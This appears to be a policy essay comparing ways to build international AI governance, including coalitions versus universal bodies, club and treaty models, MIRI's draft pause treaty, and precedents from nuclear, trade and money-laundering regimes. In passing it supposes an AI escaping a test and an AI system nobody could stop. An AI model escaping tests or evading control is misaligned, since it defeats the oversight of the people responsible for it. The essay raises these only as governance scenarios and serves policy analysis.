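Many governments have avoided choosing sides. At WAICO's launch in Shanghai, Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said he appreciated China's leadership and thought the organization could become a leading institution, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Kazakhstan had joined Pax Silica the month before. In September it also signed the Call for Control, along with Kenya and South Africa, two other WAICO founders. Kenya also belongs to the network of AI safety institutes. In *WAICO confronts Pax Silica*, a Turkish commentary, Shkurti Özdemir (2026) sees this as a way of managing dependence, since a country may need minerals, chips, models and legal standards from different partners.

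The African Union has asked for a say in how AI is governed, as well as access to the technology. *Beyond the AI arms race* (Turobov, 2026) reports that in 2022 it demanded that Africans develop their own ethics, policies and accountability rules for AI. In 2024 it called for global mechanisms to "reflect the perspectives of the Global South". Amodei's offer to share AI's benefits would not meet these demands, because a country can receive cheap medicines and computing without any say over the rules.

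India belongs to Pax Silica but has joined neither WAICO nor the Call for Control. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), an Indian commentary rather than an official statement, says India has consistently argued that governance must not make the gap between countries with advanced AI and those without it permanent. The main risk it describes is that Washington and Beijing will define an "incident" and a dangerous "capability threshold" between themselves and then present the result to everyone else. It argues that India should use the competition between them to influence those definitions now.

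In Shanghai, UN Secretary-General António Guterres backed the demand for a voice, saying that "every nation needs a seat at the table" and that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI. He was also defending the UN's role. The countries are less united than his words suggest, since some mainly want computing power, others want protection from AI accidents abroad, and many want both.

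### Slow talks and weak terms

The UN has moved slowly. Guterres appointed an advisory body on AI in 2023, and it recommended a scientific panel and a policy dialogue in 2024, but the panel didn't publish its first report, and the dialogue didn't first meet, until July 2026. Frontier models changed greatly in that time. Camelli and de Mooij, who want the UN to lead, accept that smaller groups such as the G7 can move faster on technical standards. Magliveras says the UN is not discussing a treaty to regulate AI.

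Supporters of a universal body can reply that it doesn't need every member's agreement at every step. The General Assembly approved the panel despite American opposition, and the panel then took only two months to assess the Hugging Face attack. A small group of experts could also draft standards for the full membership to consider, although an agreement among many states might still require less of each state than an agreement among a few.

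Another reply, from Turobov, is that countries do not need identical rules. He and his colleagues studied 1,041 policy documents from international bodies and found that these bodies increasingly agree on what AI governance should achieve. To make AI decisions accountable, for example, the APEC group of Pacific economies emphasises human oversight, while the Southeast Asian group ASEAN wants people to know when AI affects a decision about them. If governments accepted different methods that achieve the same aim, they could cooperate without spending years negotiating a single text.

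This works better for everyday uses of AI than for the most dangerous models. A bank in Singapore and one in Peru can explain loan decisions differently without much harm. But if one country tests whether models can help people make biological weapons and another only publishes principles, a dangerous model could reach the public through the second country. The documents also record what governments say they want, which may differ from what they enforce.

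### Authoritarian members and silent ones

Another objection is that a universal body would let authoritarian governments write or block its rules. Important decisions in the UN General Assembly need two-thirds of the votes, so 65 states could block one if every state voted. WAICO's 38 signatories, about a fifth of the UN's members, would give China more than half of those 65 votes if they all voted with it. They might not, since members such as Brazil and South Africa hold competitive elections and have their own interests.

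Democracies also block agreements. The United States objected to the UN panel in 2026, and it rejected the draft protocol for verifying the biological weapons treaty in 2001. Excluding authoritarian states would therefore not remove the risk of a veto, though it would make some rules easier to agree on, especially limits on surveillance, which China would almost certainly oppose. A universal body could leave surveillance out and deal only with dangers that every government fears. Amodei could reasonably answer that this abandons one of the main purposes of his coalition.

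Members might also join and then report nothing. Supporters of wide membership can reply that victims in other countries would sometimes report what the responsible state had hidden. Suppose an incident harms people in n other countries. Each of those countries belongs to the body with probability m, and a victim in a member country notices and reports the incident with probability r. If these chances are independent, the body hears about it with probability

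1 − (1 − mr)ⁿ.

With invented values of three affected countries (n = 3) and r = 0.3, a body that includes a fifth of all states (m = 0.2) would learn of 17 per cent of such incidents, and a body of all states (m = 1) would learn of 66 per cent. The real difference would be smaller, because victims outside the body can still warn the public, as Hugging Face did. If the harm never leaves the responsible country, n is zero and wide membership does not help. Until the verification that Ryan wants exists, a universal body would learn little about accidents inside a secretive state's laboratories.

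### A body without Washington

The American government has rejected a global regulator, and a body that included every other state would have little control over frontier AI. The United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power of the largest AI supercomputers. It also produced 59 of the 107 notable models that Phillips reports for 2025, compared with 35 from China and 13 from everywhere else. A body without the United States would therefore cover about 25 per cent of that computing power and 45 per cent of the models. A body of every state except China would cover 85 per cent of the computing power and 67 per cent of the models, and a coalition limited to democracies would cover somewhat less.

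But American companies want customers abroad. If many countries required incident reports as a condition of selling AI there, as the European Union already does, these companies would have to comply or give up those markets. The US government also remains partly involved in the discussion. It sent a White House adviser to Geneva, though she talked mainly about adoption and economic growth.

Amodei's coalition also depends on the US government, which does not support the mandatory testing central to his plan. Tanner and colleagues report that Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 asking companies to voluntarily give the government early access to some models, and that the order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing. The Trump administration does support other parts of the plan, including chip controls and secure supply chains. A coalition could therefore start with those parts and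 hope that American safety policy changes later, while a universal safety body would have to begin with much less American help.

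## Whether the order of joining changes the result

A coalition of democracies could start sooner than a universal body, because the US government already supports some of its policies. But an early start helps only if the agreement works without other countries or still works once they join. Political scientists and economists have studied this problem in treaties on trade, pollution and climate change. They disagree about whether it helps to leave reluctant countries out at first, mostly because they make different assumptions about what members must do and what outsiders lose.

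### Starting with the keenest countries

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998), in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, argued for starting with a small group. In their model, members vote on a single rule that binds them all, so each reluctant member pulls the rule towards its own preference. A group that begins with the most committed states and admits others as they become more willing should therefore cooperate more deeply than one that begins with all states.

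Suppose five countries are negotiating how strictly to test AI models, and on a scale from 0 to 10 they prefer levels of 10, 9, 8, 4 and 2. Each will accept any level up to the one it prefers, but nothing stricter. If all five negotiate and must all agree, they settle on 2. If the first three negotiate alone, they settle on 8. Other voting rules give different results.

| Votes needed to tighten the rules | All five countries | The first three |
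|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2 | 8 |
| Two-thirds | 4 | 9 |
| More than half | 8 | 9 |

With majority voting, leaving out the two reluctant countries makes little difference. But a country that loses a vote on a treaty can refuse to sign it, so the top row is often the most realistic.

The order of joining can matter even if the membership ends up the same. Suppose the first three countries agree on 8 and later admit the one that prefers 4. The newcomer would like looser rules, but any founder can veto a change, so the level stays at 8. If the same four countries had started together, they would have settled on 4, because there would have been no existing rule for a veto to preserve. With majority voting, all five countries would end at 8 in either order, because the three least strict members could outvote the other two and relax any rule above 8.

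This argument does not explain why a country that prefers 4 would join at 8. It might change its mind after seeing the rules work, or it might want something that only members get. Amodei's plan to admit countries once they meet the coalition's standards relies mainly on the second reason.

Research on other kinds of agreement partly supports starting small. Chacha and Nussipov argue in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements* that large groups reach shallower trade deals when they first negotiate because their members want different things. They expect no such problem in follow-up agreements. *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* models environmental treaties and finds that a coalition can start small and grow large.

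The comparison also depends on what "deep" means. In *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013) consider the supposed choice between depth and participation too simple, because an agreement can be deep in several ways. For instance, an AI agreement could set very specific reporting duties but no penalty for ignoring them.

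### When outsiders hold most of the risk

Strict rules achieve little if most of the danger comes from countries that have not accepted them. One way to account for this is to multiply an agreement's strictness by its members' share of the total risk, counting outsiders as having no rules. The table does this for the same five countries when everyone must agree.

| Share of the risk held by the first three | Three countries at level 8 | Five countries at level 2 |
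|---|---|---|
| 60 per cent | 4.8 | 2 |
| 25 per cent | 2 | 2 |
| 20 per cent | 1.6 | 2 |

The agreement among three countries does better than the weaker agreement among all five if the three hold more than a quarter of the risk. This break-even share is the strictness of the five-country agreement divided by that of the three-country agreement, here 2/8. If the three could agree only to strictness level 3, they would need to hold more than two-thirds of the risk to do better.

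On this measure, leaving out China alone would not reverse the result if risk follows either computing power or the number of notable models, because all other states together have well over a quarter of both. Leaving out the United States would do far more damage, since the remaining countries have only about a quarter of the computing power.

An average would be misleading, though, if one careless developer anywhere could cause a worldwide catastrophe, because the world would be only as safe as its least careful country. The narrow agreement would then score 0 and the wide one 2, however little risk the outsiders seemed to pose. So the dispute about order is partly about what kind of danger AI poses. An average suits cyberattacks by AI agents, where every country that improves its rules prevents some harm, but not an AI system that nobody could stop.

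### Different duties for different members

In all these examples, the members must adopt the same rule. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, argues that this assumption creates the conflict between breadth and depth. If two countries are willing to cut pollution sharply and a third is not, the third can have a looser limit while the first two keep strict ones, because it only wants the looser limit for itself.

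In Gilligan's model, country *i* would like to pollute at level *zᵢ* and wants every other country to pollute at 0. If *xᵢ* is what it actually does, its loss is

(xᵢ − zᵢ)² + the sum of every other country's x².

One country proposes an agreement that sets a separate limit for each country it invites. If any invited country refuses, there is no agreement that round and a country makes a new proposal. Once they agree, members punish cheating by temporarily returning to their old levels of pollution.

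Gilligan works out an example in which four countries would like to pollute at level 1 and a fifth at level 2.

| | No agreement | Four countries agree | All five agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| The country making the proposal | 1 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Each of the next three | 1 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| The fifth country | 2 | 2 | 1.34 |
| Total pollution | 6 | 3.47 | 2.18 |

Admitting the worst polluter leads three of the other countries to cut more. They benefit enough from its cut that they will sign even if the country making the proposal asks them for larger cuts in return. Total pollution is more than a third lower when the worst polluter joins as the fifth member, even though it accepts a much weaker limit than the others.

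In the same example, the fifth country's loss is 0.74 if it joins and 0.55 if the other four go ahead without it, so it would rather stay out and benefit from their restraint. It joins only because the model does not let the others go ahead after an invited country refuses, a limitation Gilligan acknowledges. Similarly, China might prefer to stay out while a coalition slows its own AI development. The coalition could threaten to do nothing until China joined, but carrying out that threat would expose its members to the dangers they wanted to avoid.

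Rivalry creates another difficulty, because in the model a country's preferred level of pollution does not depend on what others do. Gilligan notes that a different formula could make countries pollute more when others pollute less. The same may happen with AI, because a government that sees its rival slow down may speed up to overtake it. A country that accepts strict limits on its AI developers also might not keep them if its main competitor has looser ones.

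Some duties can vary between countries more easily than others. Rich countries could submit detailed incident reports within three days while poorer ones sent a short warning, without harming anyone. Rules for releasing dangerous models are harder to vary, because if one country lets its companies publish a model, people everywhere can download it. The European Union has a similar problem with its common currency, which needs one monetary policy for all the countries that use it. In the 1990s, the desire for a common policy led to proposals for a "hard core" of countries to go first.

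### Climate clubs and the price of staying out

William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, asked how to stop countries from benefiting from an agreement without joining it. He notes that a country bears only part of the damage from its own emissions, so it has little reason to pay for cutting them. If ten equal countries each considered only their own losses, they would set a carbon price at a tenth of the level that would be best for the world.

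In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) shows that growing from a small coalition does not solve this. As more countries join, members agree on a higher carbon price, and each has more to gain by leaving. In a simple version of his model, the only stable coalitions have two or three members, however many countries there are. This makes it less likely that a coalition can grow by good example.

His solution is a club whose members adopt a minimum carbon price and put the same tariff on everything they import from non-members. He tested it on 15 countries and regions:

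- With no tariff, none of them joined.
- With a target price of $25 per ton of carbon dioxide, a tariff of 3 per cent was enough to achieve all the possible gains.
- With a target of $50, a 5 per cent tariff achieved almost all of them.
- With a target of $100, some regions stayed out even at 10 per cent, the highest tariff he tried.

In one of his examples, the other high-income countries have already joined a club with a $25 target. Without a tariff, the United States would be $8.2 billion a year worse off inside the club than outside it. With a 4 per cent tariff, it would be $44.1 billion better off inside, because it would avoid the other members' tariffs and benefit from its own.

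The $100 target was too high for most countries, which preferred to pay the tariff. That left few members to impose it, so staying out cost even less. At medium tariffs, the average carbon price across the world was lower with a $100 target than with a $50 one. An AI coalition that required testing, limits on surveillance and controls on chips could lose members in the same way, and might achieve less than one that required only testing.

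Iverson (2024) combines a penalty like Nordhaus's with obligations that differ between members. A second tier of countries must charge a fixed fraction of the first tier's carbon price or face tariffs. With the United States and the European Union as the first tier, emissions cuts are four and a half times as large as they would be without coordination, but only a third of the ideal. An AI agreement could similarly require an inner group to test models before release and an outer group only to report incidents and test its largest models.

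### What could take the tariff's place

Access to advanced chips is the obvious substitute for a tariff in an AI agreement, but chip controls may lack several properties of the tariff in Nordhaus's club.

The tariff ends when a country joins, but Washington has not promised to lift its chip controls on China if China adopts certain safety rules. A penalty that continues whatever a country does may slow that country down, but gives it no reason to join. Amodei's coalition offers chips to countries that join, but for China, its conditions on repression make it resemble the club with the $100 target.

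A small tariff also benefits the countries that impose it, so they have a reason to keep it. Chip controls cost American companies sales. The US government may think the longer lead is worth that, but it still licenses some exports, and each allied government has to decide whether its own companies should give up sales too.

Nordhaus also assumes that outsiders do not retaliate, and he wants trade law changed to forbid retaliation. China could respond to a chip club by restricting exports of rare earths and other minerals.

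Perhaps the greatest difference is that an outsider may learn to make the chips itself. Suppose that losing access to foreign chips would cost a country 10, that joining would cost it 4 in freedom to develop AI, and that it can make a fraction s of the chips it needs. It will join only if

10(1 − s) > 4, which means s < 0.6.

Once the country can supply 60 per cent of its needs, the penalty no longer works. Trying to use the penalty may make that happen sooner, because the threat of losing foreign chips gives the country a reason to build chip factories. Better training methods have a similar effect by reducing the number of chips a country needs.

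China still seems to be well below that level for the most advanced chips, if the forecast of Huawei's output that Anthropic cites is right. Supporters of the coalition would then have some time, but the calculation suggests they should make China an offer while the chips are still valuable to it. If they keep the controls in place for years before negotiating, they could have little left to trade.

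The coalition could use other penalties, such as closing its markets to companies that do not report incidents. This penalty would last longer because no country can build a substitute for another country's customers, but it would have little effect on developers that give their models away. Members could also share their best models only with one another. The American order of June 2026 weakened that offer by showing that a member might suddenly lose access.

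### A different group for each task

These results suggest that one order probably doesn't suit every part of an AI agreement. Governments could instead choose a starting group for each task. Allies would control chips, because the controls work only if the countries that supply chips act together. The United States and China would develop verification, because they have most of the computing power and trust each other least. Every state would take part in incident reporting, because an AI agent can attack a computer anywhere.

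Amodei's November essay comes close to this position, and the European Union acts in a similar way by joining several groups at once.

Thompson and Verdier explain in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design* that a single agreement for everyone wastes incentives, because it offers the same terms to states that find it easy to comply and states that find it hard. Separate agreements can fit each state better, but governments must negotiate and maintain many of them. This could be a serious problem for AI verification, which has very few specialists.

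The tasks can also interfere with each other. To verify how China uses its chips, inspectors would need to know where the chips are, but that information would also help American officials find smuggled chips and tighten the export controls. China would therefore have good reason to hide the data centres that inspectors most need to see. An amnesty for chips already in China might solve this, but it would reward the smuggling that the controls are meant to stop.

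Controls can also make verification harder in the longer term. Inspectors can trace chips most easily when a few companies make them and keep sales records. If the controls push China to build a separate supply chain, foreign governments will know less about how many chips it has.

Incident reports raise a similar problem. If a Chinese company reported that its AI had escaped a test, the US government might see this as a reason to restrict chip exports further. China would then be safer keeping quiet. Governments could agree not to use reports as grounds for new controls, but it would be hard to prove why a government had tightened its rules.

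Separate talks also make it harder to trade concessions. China wants chips and the United States wants proof of what China is doing with them, so a natural bargain would exchange some access for some inspection. If Washington has promised its allies to keep the chip controls whatever happens, it cannot offer that bargain in its talks with Beijing.

So far the tracks have not blocked each other completely, since the new chip limits of November 2026 did not stop Trump and Xi from discussing military AI. But neither side was asking for inspections, which would conflict most with chip controls.

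### A staged agreement that gives up the lead

The most detailed plan for starting with the two main rivals is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published the full draft as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), and a shorter conference version followed in 2026. The treaty would stop the development of more capable general AI, possibly for decades, but people could still use existing systems.

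Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". They accept this because they think the lead has very little benefit. They estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but didn't enforce the pause worldwide, somebody else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. In their view, nobody would be safe if any country built superintelligence before researchers knew how to control it.

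The treaty measures training runs in FLOP, the number of calculations a computer performs. It would ban any run above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the 10²⁴ limit. Owners would have to use a monitored facility for any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The treaty would also restrict research into better training methods, because each year developers need only about a third as many calculations as the year before to reach the same capability.

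The full version describes six stages through which governments might reach this agreement, though it calls them a hypothetical scenario and does not recommend them.

| Stage | United States and China | Other countries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and start tracking chips | Begin talks about joining |
| 2 | Open secure channels, exchange confidential reports on important systems, and announce large training runs in advance | Disclose some information voluntarily, using the same forms |
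| 3 | Negotiate limits and test ways to verify them | Make safety commitments and help pay for research |
| 4 | Put the treaty into force | Join the treaty |
| 5 | Use the pause to solve the problems of safe superintelligence | Take part in the same work |
| 6 | Apply the solutions | Apply the solutions |

The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026 resembles part of the second stage. But the White House has not described any duty to announce training runs, so the two governments are still far from the rest of that stage.

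Starting with both the United States and China would remove one weakness of a chip club, which is that China, the country best able to build a rival supply, could do so from outside. Scher and colleagues would also deny chips and chipmaking equipment to countries outside the agreement, and would offer members security and access to AI infrastructure. But under their agreement China would help enforce the controls, and a smaller state would find it much harder to replace both American and Chinese chips.

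Latecomers would have little say, however. The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, which could later admit others. Only the council could amend the treaty, and only unanimously. Other parties could suggest changes, but the council would not have to adopt them. This arrangement would stop new members from loosening the rules, as in the earlier example with three founders, but it would also confirm the fear of countries such as India that two powers will write the rules for everyone.

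Leaving would be even harder than changing the rules. A country would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large groups of chips. If it tried to build superintelligence afterwards, it could face sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military attack. Scher and colleagues consider these threats necessary because one country's departure could restart the race. But a government that expects to lose its chips if it leaves may be more reluctant to join, especially if it doubts that the danger is as great as MIRI believes.

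Some of the steps the full version proposes for today seem more like forming a separate group for each task. It recommends keeping advanced chipmaking in a small group of countries, setting up hotlines between Washington and Beijing, and working with China on tests for biological and other weapons risks in models that anyone can download. Supporters of a coalition could accept all of these steps without agreeing to a halt.

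Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to accept the treaty. They warn that waiting makes the treaty harder to enforce, as chips spread and more countries learn to make them. If developers had already trained an AI that could do much of the work of AI research, limits on new training would no longer be enough, and inspectors would also have to control what people did with existing models. Companies already use AI to help build newer AI, so a treaty that takes years to negotiate might need those more intrusive controls from the start.

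## What earlier agreements show about order

Since 1945, governments have often had to choose their first partners for agreements on subjects from uranium to money laundering. Sometimes they began with a few allies, sometimes with a group that included a rival, and sometimes with every state. None of these cases is close enough to AI to settle the dispute, but they are the best evidence of the effects of leads, penalties and late invitations to join.

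### An offer made from a monopoly

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. On 14 June, Bernard Baruch, the American representative on the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities. The authority could punish states that broke the rules, and no country could veto the punishment. The United States would destroy its bombs once the authority was working.

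Five days later, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the opposite sequence, in which states would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and only then discuss controls. The commission approved Baruch's plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). But the plan never took effect because the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council (Wilson Center, *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*).

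Washington also tried something close to today's chip controls. In October 1946 an American delegate suggested that the United States and its allies control so much of the world's uranium that outsiders "must pay the price of admission", which meant giving up nuclear weapons. Fischer, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency who wrote its history, reports that for several years afterward the United States, Britain and Canada bought almost all the uranium mined outside the Soviet bloc. The Soviet Union found enough of its own and tested a bomb in August 1949, which some American officials had thought might take 20 years.

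This counts against the idea that a large lead produces an agreement. The United States had a monopoly on the weapon and most of the known raw material, yet the Soviet Union refused to sign and caught up in four years. The case is weaker evidence about whether a better offer would have worked. Stalin had ordered a crash programme ten months before Baruch spoke, and the plan would have let the Americans keep their bombs until the new authority was running. Baruch was also a poor bargainer. Time's *Atomic Age*, written during the talks, describes him treating the slightest suggestion of change as an outrage. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, had recommended a direct approach to Moscow in September 1945, but Fischer doubts that Stalin would have accepted that either.

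The effort to protect the monopoly hurt allies too. In the summer of 1946 Congress passed the McMahon Act, which stopped the government from sharing information about industrial uses of atomic energy with any other country until there were effective safeguards. The ban applied even to Britain and Canada, which had helped with the wartime bomb project. Britain built its own bomb and tested it in October 1952. In June 2026 an order similarly cut American allies off from Anthropic's models, though for a much shorter time.

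### An agency that allies drafted and a rival helped to finish

By 1953 the United States had lost its nuclear monopoly, and President Eisenhower asked for much less than Baruch had. In a speech to the UN General Assembly on 8 December, he proposed that the nuclear powers give some of their nuclear material to an international agency, which would distribute it for peaceful uses. The Soviet Union wanted states to renounce nuclear weapons first.

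On 1 May 1954 the United States told Moscow that it would go ahead with creating the International Atomic Energy Agency, with or without Soviet participation. It began drafting a statute with Britain and Canada, then added France, Belgium, South Africa, Australia and Portugal. Several of these countries were included because they produced uranium. The group was not a coalition of democracies, since South Africa was under apartheid and Portugal was a dictatorship. The eight planned to agree on a text and set up the agency before inviting other states to join.

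The Soviet Union dropped its precondition in November 1954, joined the talks in July 1955, and offered the agency 50 kilograms of uranium-235. In August the eight sent their draft to 84 governments. The State Department's *History of IAEA Negotiations* (1956) describes considerable opposition at the General Assembly that autumn from countries that wanted more say in the text. The eight responded by promising a conference for all prospective members and adding the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Brazil and India to the drafting group.

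The twelve unanimously approved a new draft on 18 April 1956, according to the State Department's *Working Level Meeting on the Draft Statute* (1956). At the Soviet Union's request, the draft required the agency to take security questions to the Security Council, where Moscow had a veto. India devised the formula for seats on the governing board and tried, with some Soviet support, to weaken the safeguards, the checks meant to keep civilian nuclear material out of weapons. But Fischer finds that the newcomers did not change the structure of the earlier draft. *Atoms for Peace*, a Michigan Law Review article, reports that 82 states attended the final conference and 70 of them signed the statute on 26 October 1956.

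Both sides of the AI dispute can use this case. The allies started without their rival, the Soviet Union, and wrote most of the text. The Soviet Union joined the negotiations about 15 months after the allies said they would not wait for it. But the allies had to reopen the text before other governments would support it, and the Soviet Union took part before anyone adopted it. Something other than the allies' decision to go ahead may have changed the Soviet position. Stalin had died in March 1953, and Fischer thinks an agreement would have been inconceivable in Stalin's last years.

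Soviet participation also made the Americans more ambitious. While the Soviet Union stayed out, the United States planned an agency that would only pass on requests for nuclear material, because it saw no point in handing over its own stocks if its rival kept everything. After the Soviets joined, the Americans returned to planning an agency that would hold the material itself. The usual worry is the opposite, that reluctant members make an agreement shallower. In a rivalry, a state may be willing to do more only if its rival does the same.

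Even so, the statute required members only to pay their share of the budget and to accept safeguards if they received the agency's help. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty added stronger inspections, which cover all nuclear material in member states that have no nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union built the agency together and later gave it real powers, but mostly over other countries. An AI agency that inspected everyone except American and Chinese companies would miss most of the danger.

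The People's Republic of China, a rival power, took no part in these negotiations. The Soviet Union wanted it among the main negotiators, but the United States refused to attend a conference that treated China as a power with special responsibility for peace. China tested a nuclear bomb in 1964 and did not join the IAEA until 1984.

### Export controls with and without the rival

The nearest precedent for the chip controls is the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), through which the United States and its allies limited sales of strategic technology to communist countries. CoCom began work on 1 January 1950 with seven members, and eight more joined by 1953. *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a 1979 study, attributes their early cooperation mainly to American money. In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe about $6.3 billion in aid, more than three times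 the value of Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe.

CoCom was based on a gentlemen's agreement, not a treaty. It had no power to punish members, and its decisions had to be unanimous. The list of goods members agreed not to sell grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War, and shrank to 118 by July 1958. By 1955, trade with the East was worth more than American aid, and European members were pressing for shorter lists.

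Members could also ask for exceptions. The value of approved exceptions rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977. The United States had a reputation for wanting the strictest embargo, yet it made about half of the requests. Many of its requests were for computers, an industry in which American companies led the world. Washington's decision to license sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China follows the same pattern.

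CoCom lasted for 44 years, which is good evidence that allies can maintain export controls without a treaty. But it never became an agreement with the countries it targeted. It dissolved on 31 March 1994, after the Soviet Union collapsed. Its members and other countries, including Russia, then created the Wassenaar Arrangement (Arms Control Association, *The Wassenaar Arrangement*, 1997). The new group had more members but was weaker, because members can no longer veto one another's sales. It also works by consensus, so Russia can block new controls. In 2024 the United States and several allies adopted some new controls outside the group.

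A supporter of chip controls could fairly answer that CoCom existed to hold the Soviet Union back, not to bring it in. If so, the example of CoCom supports Amodei's plan to contain regimes that never join, but not his hope that the coalition will eventually cover the world.

The same Western governments did bring in the Soviet Union when they wanted to keep nuclear technology away from third countries. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger began secret talks with other countries that sold nuclear equipment. American officials worried that competition for sales was increasing the risk of proliferation. The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* lists seven founders of what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group: Canada, France, Japan, West Germany, the United Kingdom, the United States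 and the Soviet Union. They first met in 1975. NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group* lists 48 members today, including China, which joined in 2004.

The founders of the Nuclear Suppliers Group chose one another for what they could sell. If the Soviet Union had stayed out, it could have sold to countries that Western suppliers refused. A similar AI agreement would start with the states that have frontier developers or make advanced chips, whatever their political systems. This might help to keep dangerous models away from terrorists or unstable governments. The group's example is a weaker guide to competition between the United States and China, because the superpowers already had nuclear weapons in 1975 and neither wanted more countries to get them. The group's rules are also voluntary, and India, whose nuclear test led to its creation, is still not a member.

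### Clubs that grew

The trade system shows how much a club can get from a country that wants to join. In October 1947, 23 governments signed the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which lowered tariffs among them. They included Brazil, Cuba, India and Czechoslovakia, so the founders were neither all rich nor all democratic. China was also a founder, but its Nationalist government withdrew in 1950 after losing the mainland to the Communists.

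In 1986, the People's Republic applied to resume China's place in GATT. After 15 years of negotiations, it joined GATT's successor, the World Trade Organization (WTO), on 11 December 2001. Beijing wanted secure access to foreign markets, above all the American market, where its normal tariff treatment had depended on a yearly decision. In return, it cut tariffs, opened industries to foreign companies, and accepted conditions that the founders had never faced. For example, for 12 years after China joined, other members could restrict surges of Chinese exports.

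China's entry into the World Trade Organization (WTO) is the strongest precedent for Amodei's plan to admit countries when they meet the coalition's standards, because a large authoritarian state rewrote many of its laws to join. But membership offered access to foreign customers, whom China could not replace at home, whereas it may one day replace foreign chips with its own. Joining the WTO also did not require the Communist Party to give up any political control, while Amodei's conditions on repression would.

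In January 2018, the US Trade Representative's office told Congress that it had been a mistake to support China's entry into the WTO on terms that had not led China to adopt an open, market-oriented trade policy. By then China was a full member, so the others could no longer bargain over its admission. The United States also weakened the rules it had helped to write by blocking new judges for the WTO's appeals body, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019.

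The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) grew faster. The G7 summit in Paris founded it in 1989 to fight money laundering, with the G7 countries, the European Commission and eight other countries as members, according to LatestLaws' *Financial Action Task Force (FATF)*. It relies on mutual inspections instead of a treaty. Since 2000 it has also published lists of countries with weak controls. Companies in those countries that lose business with foreign banks press their governments to comply. By 2021 it had grown from 16 members to 39, according to EPFL.

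Russia's case fits the theory that penalties lead outsiders to join. The FATF put Russia on its first blacklist in June 2000 and removed it in October 2002, after Russia changed its laws. Russia became a member in June 2003, though the other members suspended it in 2023, after its invasion of Ukraine.

China faced less pressure, because the FATF never blacklisted it. After China promised to adopt the group's recommendations and let members evaluate it, the FATF invited it to a meeting as an observer in early 2005. *FATF invite for China* quotes a European regulator who had called Chinese participation in international efforts "minimal" only months earlier. China became a full member in June 2007. Its membership may owe as much to shared interests as to pressure, because China had its own reasons to stop criminals and corrupt officials from moving money abroad.

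A similar list for AI would need companies to avoid risky countries, as banks do. For instance, chipmakers and cloud providers could refuse to serve a state that hid serious incidents, though this would hurt China only while it needs foreign chips. The FATF also started with countries that already had large banking systems, whereas most states in a coalition of democracies would have no frontier developers to inspect.

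### Verification for every state

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention was open to all states and had no way to check compliance. The Soviet Union joined at the start but secretly ran an enormous weapons programme, which President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992. A rival's signature therefore did little good without verification.

Members later tried to fix this. They agreed on a mandate in September 1994 and began negotiating in 1995. By the spring of 2001, the chairman had a compromise text. According to NTI, the text required states to declare the laboratories and activities they could most easily turn to weapons work. Inspectors would visit randomly selected sites to check the declarations, and could investigate accusations that a country was making weapons.

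About 55 states took part in the talks, and more than 50 of them wanted to use this text as the basis for an agreement. The United States rejected it on 25 July. International Information Programs' *U.S. Says Biological Weapons Protocol Would "Not Achieve its Objectives"* (2001), an official American account, gives two reasons: the protocol would not make it easier to verify compliance, and it would put national security and companies' confidential information at risk. Rissanen's *A Turning Point to Nowhere?* (2001) recounts that the negotiators' last session ended on 18 August without agreement even on a final report. In December the United States proposed ending the process. Dando and Whitby, in *The Chemical Weapons Convention as a Model for WMD Elimination* (2025), find it hard not to conclude that the next two decades were wasted.

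Some specialists think the talks would have failed anyway, because a few states wanted to weaken the convention and were holding out for concessions. That would support starting with a smaller group. But the objection that ended the talks came from the United States, which would lead any coalition of democracies, so excluding its rivals would not have removed the objection. Inspecting AI companies would raise a similar problem with trade secrets.

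### Reporting accidents and outbreaks

Two agreements on reporting are closer to what governments now want for AI. One followed the explosion of a Soviet reactor at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government did not disclose the accident for two days, until a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation.

The IAEA's board decided on 21 May 1986 to have two conventions drafted, one on reporting nuclear accidents and one on helping countries that suffer them. Experts from member states agreed on both texts in a four-week meeting that summer, according to United Nations records. The agency's members adopted the conventions on 26 September, and the reporting convention entered into force on 27 October, six months after the Chernobyl explosion. Fischer calls this a speed record for intergovernmental agreements. The reporting convention now has 136 parties, according to the Nuclear Energy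 Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*.

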